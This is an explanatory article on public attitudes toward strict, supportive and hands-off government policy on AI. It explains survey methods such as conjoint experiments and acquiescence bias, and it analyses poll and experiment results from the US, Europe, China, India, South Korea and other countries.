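# Public attitudes toward strict versus supportive government regulation of AI

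## Strict and supportive AI policy, and how attitudes to them are measured

Public attitudes toward AI regulation are citizens' views on whether governments should restrain artificial intelligence, promote it or leave it alone. Pollsters and academics study these views through sample surveys and survey experiments. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) argue that rules that match what citizens want are more likely to win compliance and sustain trust, and that public opinion increasingly limits which rules elected officials can credibly propose.

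Strict regulation means binding rules that limit how companies and public bodies develop or use AI, such as bans, mandatory testing, audits, and liability for harm. Supportive policy means state action to speed the development or adoption of AI, such as subsidies, tax credits, public computing capacity, or rules written to help innovation. Hands-off policy gives AI developers neither special rules nor special help, though they must still obey ordinary laws, such as those on fraud or employment.

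Strict regulation, state support and leaving AI development alone are separate options, and a government can combine the first two. It can require an audit of diagnostic software and also pay hospitals to buy it. Many polls ask people to choose between rules and free development, and never mention state support. In July 2023, for example, the pollster YouGov and the AI Policy Institute asked US voters whether the government should regulate AI, because industry will move too quickly, or whether industry should regulate itself, because it has more expertise. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law et al., 2025) reports that 57% chose the government, 18% chose self-regulation and 26% were unsure. Respondents could not choose government funding of AI. A voter who wanted both audits and subsidies therefore counted as a supporter of regulation, while one who wanted subsidies without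 audits probably counted as a supporter of self-regulation, along with people who wanted no state involvement.

### How governments combine the options

The European Union has broad, binding rules on AI and also funds it. Its 2024 AI Act bans a few practices, including social scoring, and requires risk management, documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. The public share is up to €10 billion from EU and national budgets, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), and the Commission expects another €20 billion from private investors. Public bodies will buy computing time at the centres, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI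 Gigafactories Call* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU had firmly committed only about €1 billion of the public share when the tender opened.

The US federal government favours fewer restrictions on AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs agencies to find regulations that hinder AI and revise or repeal them, and to consider a state's AI rules when deciding on AI-related funding. The plan also includes supportive policies, such as faster permits for data centres and chip factories and wider access to computing power for researchers. Respondents to a poll on "regulation or free markets" could not express a preference for this combination of hands-off regulation and fairly active support.

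South Korea's AI Basic Act (also translated as the AI Framework Act) combines support for AI with binding rules. It passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026, making the country the second jurisdiction, after the EU, with a comprehensive AI law, according to Yoo (2026), *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank ITIF, outlines the act's structure. A presidential committee approves a national plan, which the science ministry renews every three years. Chapter 3 contains the supportive measures, which cover research and development, data infrastructure, help for start-ups, industrial clusters and data centres. Chapter 4 contains the binding duties. Companies must disclose their use of generative AI, take safety measures for systems trained with more computing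 power than a set threshold, and assess and document the risks of "high-impact" systems, which are those that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. A system can fall under both the computing-power and the high-impact rules, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

ITIF approves of most of the measures to promote AI but calls the regulatory mandates blunt. The mandates are also light in practice for now. The science ministry speaks of "minimum regulation" and, according to the US International Trade Administration, is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year. Meanwhile, the government's AI budget has grown from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion in 2026. If a pollster asked Koreans in 2026 whether their country's AI rules are strict, either yes or no would be a reasonable answer.

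### The survey instruments

The simplest way to measure these attitudes is with an agree/disagree item, which asks respondents how far they agree with a statement. For example, a survey might ask, "The government should require safety tests for AI systems. Do you strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree?" Such items are cheap and easy to repeat, and they show how widely people accept an idea when they consider it alone. But they don't require respondents to make trade-offs. The same person can agree that the state should test AI, subsidise it and avoid interfering with it, and the answers won't show which of these the person would give up first.

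Agree/disagree items also suffer from acquiescence bias, the tendency of some people to agree with any statement. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* notes that less educated and less informed respondents do this more often, and recommends asking people to choose between alternative statements instead. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023), Hill and Roberts ran six surveys in the United States and China with 53 questions, each in an original and a reversed wording. For example, some respondents judged the statement that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and others judged the statement that he did not. Without acquiescence bias, both versions would yield the same share of believers. On most questions the shares differed, and on some the original wording overstated belief by 40 or 50 percentage points.

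Comparing the two versions also lets researchers correct for the habit of agreeing. Suppose 80% of one group agree that AI needs strict rules, while 60% of another group disagree that AI does *not* need strict rules. If the habit is equally strong in both groups, the true figure is halfway between, at 70%, and the habit added 10 points to the first result. Hill and Roberts tested mostly rumours and facts, so their numbers do not apply directly to opinions about policy. But one explanation of the habit is that people agree when they do not know how to answer, and many people have had little occasion to form a view on AI policy. Dreksler and colleagues report that one large international survey, from October 2022, used the reversed wording, and 71% disagreed that AI regulation is not needed while 17% agreed. With that wording, the habit of agreeing lowers the measured support for rules.

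A "too much or too little" item asks people to judge current policy: "Is the government doing too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI?" In September 2023, 60% of British respondents to an Ipsos poll answered too little, 3% too much, and 24% were unsure. The item shows whether people want more or less regulation, which is often what a minister wants to know. It doesn't show how much more or less, since "too little" covers both people who want one more labelling rule and people who want a ban. It also relies on respondents knowing what the government is doing now. Answers are hard to compare between countries, because a German and an American who both answer "too little" are judging very different bodies of law. Pollsters could ask the same question about state spending on AI and compare the two answers.

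A forced-choice question makes the respondent pick one of two or more stated positions. A survey might ask, "Which comes closer to your view? The government should make sure AI is safe, even if that slows development. Or: the government should help AI develop quickly, even if some risks remain." Because there is no single statement to agree with, acquiescence has little effect, and the answer reveals a priority. But the question writer decides which goals compete. The example has no option for someone who thinks safety testing would speed adoption by making people trust the products, or for someone who wants no policy at all. The format also counts a slight preference the same as a strong one.

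### The conjoint experiment and the marginal mean

In a conjoint experiment, respondents make many choices between invented proposals instead of a single choice. The researcher lists a few features of a policy and two or more values for each. A computer draws the values at random and shows two proposals side by side. One might combine mandatory testing, enforcement by a national ministry and costs borne by companies, while the other combines a tax credit for AI firms, an international agency and costs borne by taxpayers. The respondent picks one, then sees a new pair. Because the values are random, the other features are spread evenly over thousands of pairs, so if people choose proposals with mandatory testing more often, mandatory testing must be the cause.

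The usual summary is the marginal mean, the average rate at which people choose proposals that contain a given feature. Take 1,000 pairs, in which half of the 2,000 proposals contain mandatory testing and the other half a tax credit:

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Proposals with testing | Of these, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both proposals have testing | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| Both have the tax credit | 250 | 0 | 0 |
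| One of each | 500 | 500 | 330 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 580 |

The marginal mean for testing is 580 / 1,000 = 0.58. Respondents chose 1,000 proposals in all, so the other 420 had the tax credit, and its marginal mean is 0.42. A value of 0.50 would mean that the feature made no difference. These figures understate the preference for testing, since respondents chose it in 330 (66%) of the 500 pairs that set it against the tax credit. The marginal mean is closer to 0.50 because it also counts pairs in which both proposals had testing, and respondents always chose exactly one of the two. The same effect applies to the seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, where a given feature matched in about 43% of pairs.

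A marginal mean also does not show how many people prefer a proposal. Suppose 40% of respondents care intensely about testing and always choose it over the tax credit, while 60% mildly prefer the tax credit but decide mainly on other features, and so choose testing in 43% of the direct contests. Testing again wins about 66% of those contests, even though most respondents prefer the tax credit. A low score does not necessarily mean that people reject a proposal either, since they may like tax credits but like testing more. For this reason, many researchers also ask respondents to rate each proposal separately. Finally, each card must be short because people can weigh only a handful of features at a time, and the results do not reflect anything the researcher leaves out, including the option of doing nothing.

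### Experiments with wording and information

A framing experiment tests whether describing AI differently changes support for the same policy. For example, half of the respondents, chosen at random, read that AI could help doctors find tumours earlier, while the other half read that it could put many office workers out of a job. Everyone then answers the same question about strict rules. Since the two groups are alike apart from chance, a gap between their answers comes from what they read. Pew Research Center uses the same method to test question wording. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question mentioned that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Such experiments show that an argument can change people's answers, but they usually measure the effect a minute later. They do not show whether it would last a month or persist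 after people heard an opposing argument.

A public consultation survey gives all respondents a briefing and arguments from both sides before it asks for their view. They might read half a page on a proposed licence for advanced AI models, then rate an argument for it (untested systems could do serious harm) and one against (licences favour large companies that can afford lawyers), and then decide. Their answers are closer to considered judgments than unprepared replies are, and the method suits technical proposals that few people have heard of. The results depend heavily on who writes the arguments. Dreksler and colleagues give this warning about several American polls from 2023 that presented a case for and against each policy, and they add that people often cite such results without mentioning the arguments. The results are also hard to use for predicting politics, because most voters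 have not read the briefing. Unless a comparison group answers without the briefing, researchers also cannot tell what the briefing changed.

### Samples and margins of error

All these instruments rest on samples. The margin of error is the range around a result within which the figure for the whole population probably lies. At the customary 95% level of confidence it is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

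where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of respondents. For an even split among 1,000 people this comes to 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000) = 0.031, about 3 percentage points either way. If pollsters drew such a sample over and over, about 95% of the ranges they calculated would contain the true figure. Small groups are much less certain: for 250 young men within that sample the margin is about 6 points. It is also about 6 points for the *difference* between two groups of 500 in a framing experiment, so a gap of 4 points there could well be luck.

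The margin of error formula assumes random selection. Some surveys come close to this. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, questioned 1,320 American adults from an online panel whose members are recruited at random. Quota samples are cheaper and more common in international work. A survey company invites volunteers from its online panel and fills set numbers of places by age, gender and education until the sample resembles the country on those traits. Lundgren and Tallberg obtained at least 2,000 people per country in this way. The volunteers may still differ from the rest of the population in other respects. They are all online, which is a problem in a study of attitudes to a digital technology, especially in countries where many people are not. The margin of error does not account for such differences, however large the sample. It also does not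 account for careless answers. An earlier Pew study, cited by Dreksler and colleagues, found that 4 to 7% of respondents from volunteer panels gave bogus answers that leaned positive, which would inflate support for both audits and subsidies. Comparisons between random groups within one sample are less affected, because each group contains the same kinds of volunteers.

### The size of the literature

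AI SHARE is the best measure of how much pollsters have asked about AI. The Governance and Responsible AI Lab at Purdue University built the database with partners at other American universities. Its first version contains 1,872 English-language survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023, and over half of the surveys date from 2022 and 2023. Coverage is uneven across countries, with 31% of the questions put to people in the United States, 10% to people in the United Kingdom, and fewer than 10% exclusively to people in the Global South.

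The studies also vary in quality. Among 112 studies, 43% recruited people online without any quotas or adjustments, 39% used some quotas or adjustments, and only 18% used probability samples. Just 11% of questions offered a "don't know" option, even though many people have no opinion on the subject. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* that pollsters also word their questions so differently that the results are hard to compare. When two polls a year apart disagree, opinion may have changed or the questions may just have been worded differently, and few organisations have repeated the same question for long enough to tell.

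## The case that citizens want tight rules first

On one reading of the evidence, citizens want governments to prevent harm from AI, and they do not want AI companies to regulate themselves. The argument for prevention is that compensation often comes too late. A court can award money to a man arrested after a false facial-recognition match, but he has still spent the night in a cell, and no court can undo a strike by an autonomous weapon. On this view, developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it. The argument against self-regulation is that a company earns money by releasing a product early, while other people bear much of the harm if it fails, so the company has a reason to test too little. People who hold this position need not oppose innovation, but they think safety should come first when the two conflict.

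Many American polls fit this view. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters, 68% supported a formal government review of the most advanced AI models before wide release, according to the Miami Herald. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. But respondents to these questions did not have to weigh safety against anything else.

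### The seven-country experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg set safety against innovation in December 2025, in a survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Their conjoint experiment varied three features of the proposed rules:

- The purpose of the rules was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
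- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set, respondents read a short text that gave both sides. The text on policing mentioned efficiency and security as benefits, and bias, over-policing and loss of privacy as risks. After each choice, respondents also rated both proposals on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The researchers had registered their main hypotheses in advance, which limits the scope for picking out chance patterns in the data.

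### Safety against innovation

Respondents preferred safety to innovation by about 12 percentage points (marginal means of 0.56 and 0.44). In pairs that set the two purposes against each other, they must have chosen safety about 61% of the time.

The preference for strict rules hardly varied across uses of AI, with a gap of 12.1 points for the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare. Careless answers do not explain the preference, which was slightly stronger among the 61% of respondents who passed a demanding attention check. To pass, they had to tick "radio" and "TikTok" whatever their real news sources were.

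The preference for safety was weaker in the ratings, where a safety purpose raised a proposal's score by only 0.22 points on the seven-point scale. In the researchers' regression, the most popular combination (safety, government, international) has a predicted rating of about 4.8 and the least popular (innovation, firms, national) about 4.5, both above the neutral point of 4. Respondents therefore mildly supported rules written to help innovation, and supported safety rules slightly more. The experiment is good evidence that people rank safety higher when they have to choose, but it offers little evidence that they object to innovation as a goal.

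### Results by country

The results behind this average differ greatly between countries. The first three columns of figures below show the gap in percentage points between the two versions of each feature, and the last shows average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation". Gaps marked "n.s." are not statistically significant, meaning chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

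| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national | AI requires regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 | 5.54 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 | 5.30 |
| US | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 (n.s.) | 5.40 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0 (n.s.) | +7.0 | 5.07 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 | 5.28 |
| India | +3.0 (n.s.) | +1.6 (n.s.) | +5.4 | 4.77 |
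| China | +1.3 (n.s.) | +10.5 | −4.0 | 5.59 |
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 | 5.28 |

British and German respondents strongly preferred safety, while Chinese respondents barely distinguished between the two purposes. The p-value for China is 0.072, which means that if Chinese people were indifferent, about 7 in 100 such surveys would show a gap at least this large by chance. The researchers' threshold for statistical significance was 5 in 100, and the Indian gap also narrowly misses it. Both gaps are significant without the survey weights, which correct for groups underrepresented in the sample. Some weights in India are as high as 17, because only 5% of respondents there had little education, and such large weights make the estimate less precise. Indians and Chinese therefore probably do lean towards safety, but only slightly.

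Any claim about "citizens" in general depends on how countries are weighted. The pooled result counts each country about equally, although China and India have roughly four-fifths of the seven countries' combined population. Weighting them by population would shrink the gap from 12 points to about 5. "Safety first" describes opinion in the UK, Germany and the US much better than opinion in China and India.

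China also had the highest average agreement that AI requires regulation. The Chinese state directs much of the economy, so people there may well think of regulation as a way to guide an industry and help it grow. Chinese and British respondents who want AI regulated may have quite different laws in mind, but they would give the same answer to a poll that asks only about "regulation".

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about growth because both countries have large AI sectors and are at an earlier stage of economic development. That is plausible, but seven countries are too few to test it. Brazil is also a middle-income country, yet its gap is three times India's.

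### Whether firms should police themselves

The evidence that citizens oppose self-regulation is much weaker than the evidence that they favor safety. On average, respondents preferred government authorities to technology firms by 2.9 points, about a quarter of the gap for safety. They preferred government by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 points for warfare, but showed no clear preference between the two for the workplace. Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Lundgren and Tallberg link this result to earlier research in which people turned to non-state bodies where their state was poorly equipped to govern a complex subject.

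This opinion may be less settled than even the 2.9 points suggest. Respondents saw the three domains in random order. Compared with the first domain they saw, their preference for government was 4.0 points stronger in the second and 2.9 points stronger in the third. Since the overall average was 2.9 points, the preference in the first domain must have been less than 1 point. Many people seem to have had no firm view on who should write the rules and to have formed one as they went along. The preference for safety did not change significantly with the order.

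People with more confidence in their government leaned somewhat more towards government rules, as did those who answered three factual questions about AI correctly. People with more confidence in technology companies leaned somewhat less towards government rules, but still slightly preferred them.

A Fox News poll of American voters from December 2025 found a similar split over who should oversee AI. Some part of government was the choice of 61%, about twice the 28% who chose the technology industry. The industry was still the most common single answer, because the government share was divided among state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). About one in ten voters wanted no regulation.

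Some people may distrust both the government and technology companies. According to Navigator Research, Americans most trust independent experts outside government and the AI industry to regulate AI, but Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents could not choose such a body. Those who distrusted both options probably chose between them almost at random, which would pull the result towards zero. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports that distrust of the big technology companies crosses party lines in the US. So the small gap in the experiment may reflect doubts about government more than faith in companies.

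### National or international rules

Respondents preferred international to national rules by 2.9 points on average. The preference was strongest for warfare (5.0 points), where one country's restraint is of limited use if its rivals show none, and weaker for the workplace (2.2) and policing (1.6). South Africans favoured international rules most, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg note that the United States and China are the two leading AI powers and have the most to lose from sharing control.

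The word "international" doesn't specify which countries would take part. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, found that more people trust their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trust the US or China. A German who likes rules agreed by many countries may be thinking mainly of the EU, and might answer differently about a treaty that the US and China had drafted. Americans were indifferent to international rules in the experiment, yet 57% of US voters in a September 2026 poll thought it was a good idea for the US and China to cooperate on AI. Cooperation may appeal to them more than giving up national control over the rules.

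### Which respondents favour regulation and safety

Before the experiment, all respondents had answered the question whether AI requires regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg used a regression to find out which traits went with agreement. A regression estimates how much difference one trait makes among people who are alike on the other traits in the model. The largest differences, in points on the seven-point scale, were these:

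| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| High v low education | +0.66 |
| Sees AI as a risk v as an opportunity | +0.63 |
| High v low income | +0.62 |
| Aged 65 or over v 18 to 34 | +0.60 |
| Knows more v less about AI | +0.26 |

Gender, occupation, left–right ideology, trust in government and trust in technology firms made no significant difference to support for regulation. The result for occupation is surprising, given how much of the public debate concerns jobs. Acquiescence bias cannot explain the education gap, since it would have raised agreement most among less educated people, and they agreed less. The model explains only about 15% of the variation in answers.

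The link between perceived risk and support for regulation is also weak and uneven. Across the whole sample, the correlation was 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who called AI neither an opportunity nor a risk scored 0.21 points lower on the regulation question than those who saw an opportunity. Perhaps some respondents with no opinion ticked the middle of every scale, which would put them well below the average of 5.28 on that question.

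The researchers then split the sample in six ways and compared what each side chose in the experiment. People preferred safety more strongly if they saw AI as a risk rather than an opportunity, if they found its consequences unpredictable, or if they expected it to harm them personally. People who wanted their country to work with others even if it lost some sovereignty preferred international rules, while those who rejected such cooperation had almost no preference between the levels. Left–right ideology made little difference to any of the three features, although the researchers had predicted that people on the left would favour government more strongly.

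The last split compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of the three. The elite group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. If these people resemble those who make policy, this could help explain why governments put more weight on innovation than the public does. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the mix of countries may account for part of the result. About 48% of the Indian respondents and 35% of the Chinese counted as having a high income, against roughly 13% in Germany, the UK and the US. The elite group therefore probably contains many people from the two countries with the weakest preference for safety, one of which also has the strongest preference for government.

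The same problem could affect the comparison by perceived risk. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI, so they are likely to be overrepresented among people who see it as an opportunity. Some of the apparent effect of optimism may therefore be a difference between China and the other countries. Comparing respondents within each country would settle this.

### Rules that slow AI down

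The experiment's proposals did not mention slower progress, higher prices or losing ground to a rival country, so respondents could choose safety and assume that everything else would stay the same. Some simpler polls do mention such drawbacks.

In autumn 2025 YouGov asked people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain whether they thought it more important that governments put "effective regulations in place, even if this slows down ..." or that new technology "can be developed freely, even if this means that the industry is less regulated". Between 55% and 73% chose regulation, and between 11% and 20% chose free development. In Germany the figures were 59% and 19%, with 22% undecided. The samples were of ordinary size (1,033 adults in Romania, for example), according to YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025). Even the narrowest lead for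 regulation was at least 35 points, far outside the margin of error.

Some of that lead probably comes from the word "effective", which assumes that regulation would work. That is one of the things critics of AI regulation doubt. The drawback in the statement, "slows down the development of AI", is also mild. It might mean a cancer drug that arrives five years late or a chatbot that improves a little less each year, and people who expect little from AI may see a delay as a benefit.

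The results show that fear of AI is not the only reason to want rules. Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz report in *Europeans are embracing AI, but still want tighter regulations* that Spain had the highest support for regulation, at 73%. It was also the most optimistic country. In a YouGov research paper, English, Posthofen and colleagues report that 37% of Spaniards felt positive about AI and 20% negative, and that majorities chose regulation in every country where YouGov asked the question. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the people most worried about AI were the keenest on safety. Both findings can be true because one compares countries and the other compares individuals. Spaniards may expect more than others from both AI and regulation.

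American polls name a different price, which is falling behind China. In the Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, a monthly survey of registered voters, took up the same trade-off on 26–28 September 2026 with 2,200 people. The results, published in HarrisX's *Our Partnerships*, were:

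- 74% supported a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.
- 66% put such an agency ahead of competition with China.
- 66% supported slowing AI development to account for possible risks.
- 58% said there should be more AI regulations.

In the poll, 74% wanted an agency to regulate AI but only 58% wanted more regulations, a gap far too large to be chance given the margin of error of about 2 points. Some voters may want an agency to enforce the existing rules. Others may have responded to the word "bipartisan", which appeals to Americans tired of party conflict. In answer to a question unrelated to AI in the poll's November edition, 79% said President Trump should try to work with the Democrats. The 58% is probably the better estimate of how many voters want stricter rules, and the 74% includes some who mainly want politicians to cooperate.

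Demand for a slowdown has been steady. In the July 2026 Harvard CAPS / Harris Poll (2026), 68% of 1,776 registered voters said the US should slow AI development until stronger safeguards were in place. About half (53%) said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured slowing down, and 15% said less likely. People are poor judges of what will decide their vote, so the 53% is better read as a sign of approval than as a forecast. Most voters also don't want to halt the industry. In September, 55% said AI mostly helps society, and 53% opposed a ban on building data centres in their state.

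### Whether policy is out of line with opinion

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude from their experiment that AI governance is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand". When they classify existing policies by the same three features, the EU's AI Act comes closest to the most popular combination (safety, government, international), and the US approach comes closest to the least popular (innovation, firms, national). Their model predicts that respondents would choose a proposal with the most popular combination about 59% of the time and one with the least popular about 41%.

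For the US, the claim is partly right. Among American respondents, the same model gives 60% and 40%. Nearly 17 points of the 20-point gap come from preferring safety to innovation, and about 3 from preferring government to firms. The choice between national and international rules contributes almost nothing. These respondents therefore gave no sign of objecting to a national approach, and only a weak sign of objecting to self-regulation. Their disagreement with federal policy is mainly about whether it should put safety or innovation first.

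The claim doesn't fit China well. Lundgren and Tallberg write that Chinese policy matches public preferences on government authority but departs from them on the level at which rules are set and, to some extent, on the rules' purpose. That is true of average preferences across the seven countries, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and were nearly indifferent between safety and innovation. A state-led national policy that pursues both is close to what they chose.

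The larger difficulty is that the experiment did not offer the policies governments are debating. Every proposal was a form of regulation, so people who wanted no special rules for AI had to pick some anyway. "Innovation" was presented as a purpose of the rules, with no mention of subsidies, tax credits or public computing capacity, and no explanation of how rules would strengthen it. Respondents saw neither the US mix of deregulation and active support nor the EU's mix of binding rules and public money. Their choices show that most people prefer rules that protect them to rules that help the industry, but not whether they would reject help for the industry if it came alongside protective rules.

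Polls about actual policies are a more direct test, and they do point to a gap in the US. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI developers to submit their models voluntarily for a government security review. About a week later, the AI Policy Institute found 68% support for a formal review before release. The question did not ask people to choose between a voluntary and a mandatory review, so some of the 68% may be content with the order. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in another Fox News poll, taken in May, most registered voters thought protecting the public interest should take priority over promoting innovation, and 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

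In Europe, too, leaders have moved towards lighter rules with little sign that voters asked for them. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports that citizens in six countries were far less enthusiastic about deregulation than their governments. YouGov contrasts its own results with the position national and EU leaders took at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, which YouGov sums up as "regulation out, investment in". Majorities in all seven countries it surveyed put regulation ahead of free development, which is a fair challenge to "regulation out". The results have no bearing on "investment in", because YouGov's question, like many others, did not mention state support.

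## The case that citizens want the state to promote AI

YouGov asked Europeans about regulation but not about public funding, which some people think matters more. They expect AI to raise incomes, speed up science and strengthen the countries that build it. They argue that a country that restrains AI while others keep developing it will first lose growth, then have to buy the technology from abroad on terms that foreign companies and governments set. In their view, delaying a medicine also harms patients, even though nobody can identify them.

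Supporters of promotion go beyond opposing heavy rules and argue that the state should actively help, because private companies won't build enough by themselves. Data centres need power stations and fast internet connections, which also bring much of their benefit to other users. A discovery in one laboratory soon helps its rivals, so the company that paid for it collects only part of the return. Supporters want the state to make up the difference. According to Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, China's leaders regard AI as one of eight technologies critical to modernising the country. Corvino and Li add that some observers see Western fears of AI catastrophe as a rich-world worry, or even as an attempt to hold back developing countries.

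The claim is that people who expect to gain from AI want their government to promote it. Asia and the emerging economies are the best places to test this, because people there expect to gain the most.

### The South Korean result

Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, includes a chart headed "AI innovation vs. AI regulation" that puts 70% of South Koreans on the side of innovation. A reader who saw only this chart might conclude that Koreans do not want AI regulated.

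The original question was narrower. Ipsos (2026), which ran the survey for Google, asked which of two things was more important, "even if neither is exactly right":

- "Protecting industries that may be impacted by AI through AI regulation"
- "Fostering advancements in science, medicine, and other fields through AI innovation"

The chart shortens the wording of both options, and the chapter's text refers readers to it for a different question about whether AI will create or eliminate jobs. Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries, not including China, between 22 September and 10 October 2025. The table shows the results for eleven countries, in per cent, along with three other questions from the same survey.

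| Country | Innovation over protecting industries | Supports government investment for AI | More excited than concerned about AI | Expects AI to change the economy for the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 71 | 84 | 80 | 78 |
| South Korea | 70 | 82 | 65 | 68 |
| Japan | 67 | 58 | 44 | 57 |
| Mexico | 66 | 74 | 69 | 54 |
| France | 65 | 54 | 43 | 28 |
| Brazil | 62 | 64 | 61 | 50 |
| Singapore | 53 | 75 | 56 | 57 |
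| UAE | 53 | 82 | 71 | 61 |
| US | 53 | 53 | 33 | 30 |
| South Africa | 47 | 75 | 65 | 53 |
| India | 46 | 74 | 69 | 54 |
| All 21 | 58 | 65 | 53 | 45 |

Ipsos estimates that each figure outside the US could be off by about 5 points either way, so the survey cannot reliably rank South Korea above Nigeria, Japan or even Germany, where 63% chose innovation. India, South Africa and Ireland leaned towards protecting industries, but by so little that opinion there may be evenly split. Innovation also led overall in the previous survey, by 59% to 41%, and Google and Ipsos' *Our life with AI* put the share for innovation at 64% in emerging markets, 58% in both Europe and Asia-Pacific, and 53% in the US and Canada.

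Still, the 70% is weak evidence about attitudes to rules in general. The only regulation the question offered was protection for industries. A Korean who wanted companies to test their models for safety, or wanted protection from fraud, could not say so. The other option mentioned medicine, which almost everyone likes. Most Germans chose innovation on this question, yet in YouGov's poll the same autumn most Germans put effective regulation ahead of free development. The result also doesn't show support for state help, because neither option mentions it.

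### Where people are optimistic

Hope about AI varies by region in the way supporters of state promotion would expect. Stanford HAI cites a second Ipsos survey, of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. On average, 59% said AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, while 52% said the products make them nervous. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. In China, 78% expected AI to reduce the time it takes them to get things done, compared with 56% across all the countries.

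The gap between China and the West dates back to at least 2022. Corvino and Li cite an Ipsos survey from that year in which 78% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, compared with 35% of Americans. By 2025 the share had risen by 9 points in China, 12 in Germany and 10 in France, though the two European countries started from a much lower level.

Asian countries also differ a good deal from one another. In the survey for Google, only 44% of Japanese respondents were more excited than concerned, about the same as in France. Yet 57% thought AI would improve the economy within five years, and just 12% thought it would make it worse. Japanese respondents seem to expect their country to gain but aren't very enthusiastic themselves, and only about half thought people like them would benefit.

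Indians are both enthusiastic about AI and frightened of it. Seven in ten were more excited than concerned, but 46% thought it extremely or very likely that AI would destroy humanity by 2050, about twice the average of 22%. Also about twice the average, 31% expected to have to find an entirely new role or industry. Stanford HAI reports that nervousness about AI rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise in any country. These fears probably help explain why Indians, despite their excitement, did not put innovation ahead of protecting industries.

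### Support for public investment

In its survey for Google, Ipsos included one question about state promotion of AI, which was whether people supported "government investment in high-speed internet and electrical generation to support AI". Across the 21 countries, 65% did and 22% did not. A majority supported it in every country, from 53% in the US to 84% in Nigeria. Only 12% of South Koreans and 11% of people in the UAE were opposed. Japan was again the Asian exception, with 58% in favour and 23% who didn't know.

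The country figures fit the claim that people who expect to gain want the state to help. Across the 21 countries, the share of people who are more excited than concerned correlates at about 0.9 with the share who support investment. Support for investment correlates at only about 0.1 with choosing innovation over protecting industries. For example, Indians were much keener than the Japanese on public investment but much less inclined to choose innovation. The innovation question, which produced the much-quoted Korean figure, is therefore a poor guide to whether a country's people want the state to spend money on AI.

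Even the 0.9 figure needs some caution, because it compares countries and does not show that the optimists within each country are the ones who want investment. People in some countries may also be more likely to approve of whatever a pollster suggests. Nigerians, Koreans and people in the UAE were well above average in their support for other proposals in the survey too, such as governments using AI to help citizens with public services.

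The wording also makes it easy to say yes. Ipsos didn't mention costs, taxes or other uses for the money, and electricity and fast internet are useful even to people who never use AI. A Nigerian household with frequent power cuts has good reason to want more generating capacity, whatever it thinks of chatbots. Support for a tax credit for AI companies, or for a public computing centre that only researchers can use, might be much lower. The share strongly in favour also varied, from 57% in Nigeria to 35% in South Korea and 11% in Japan.

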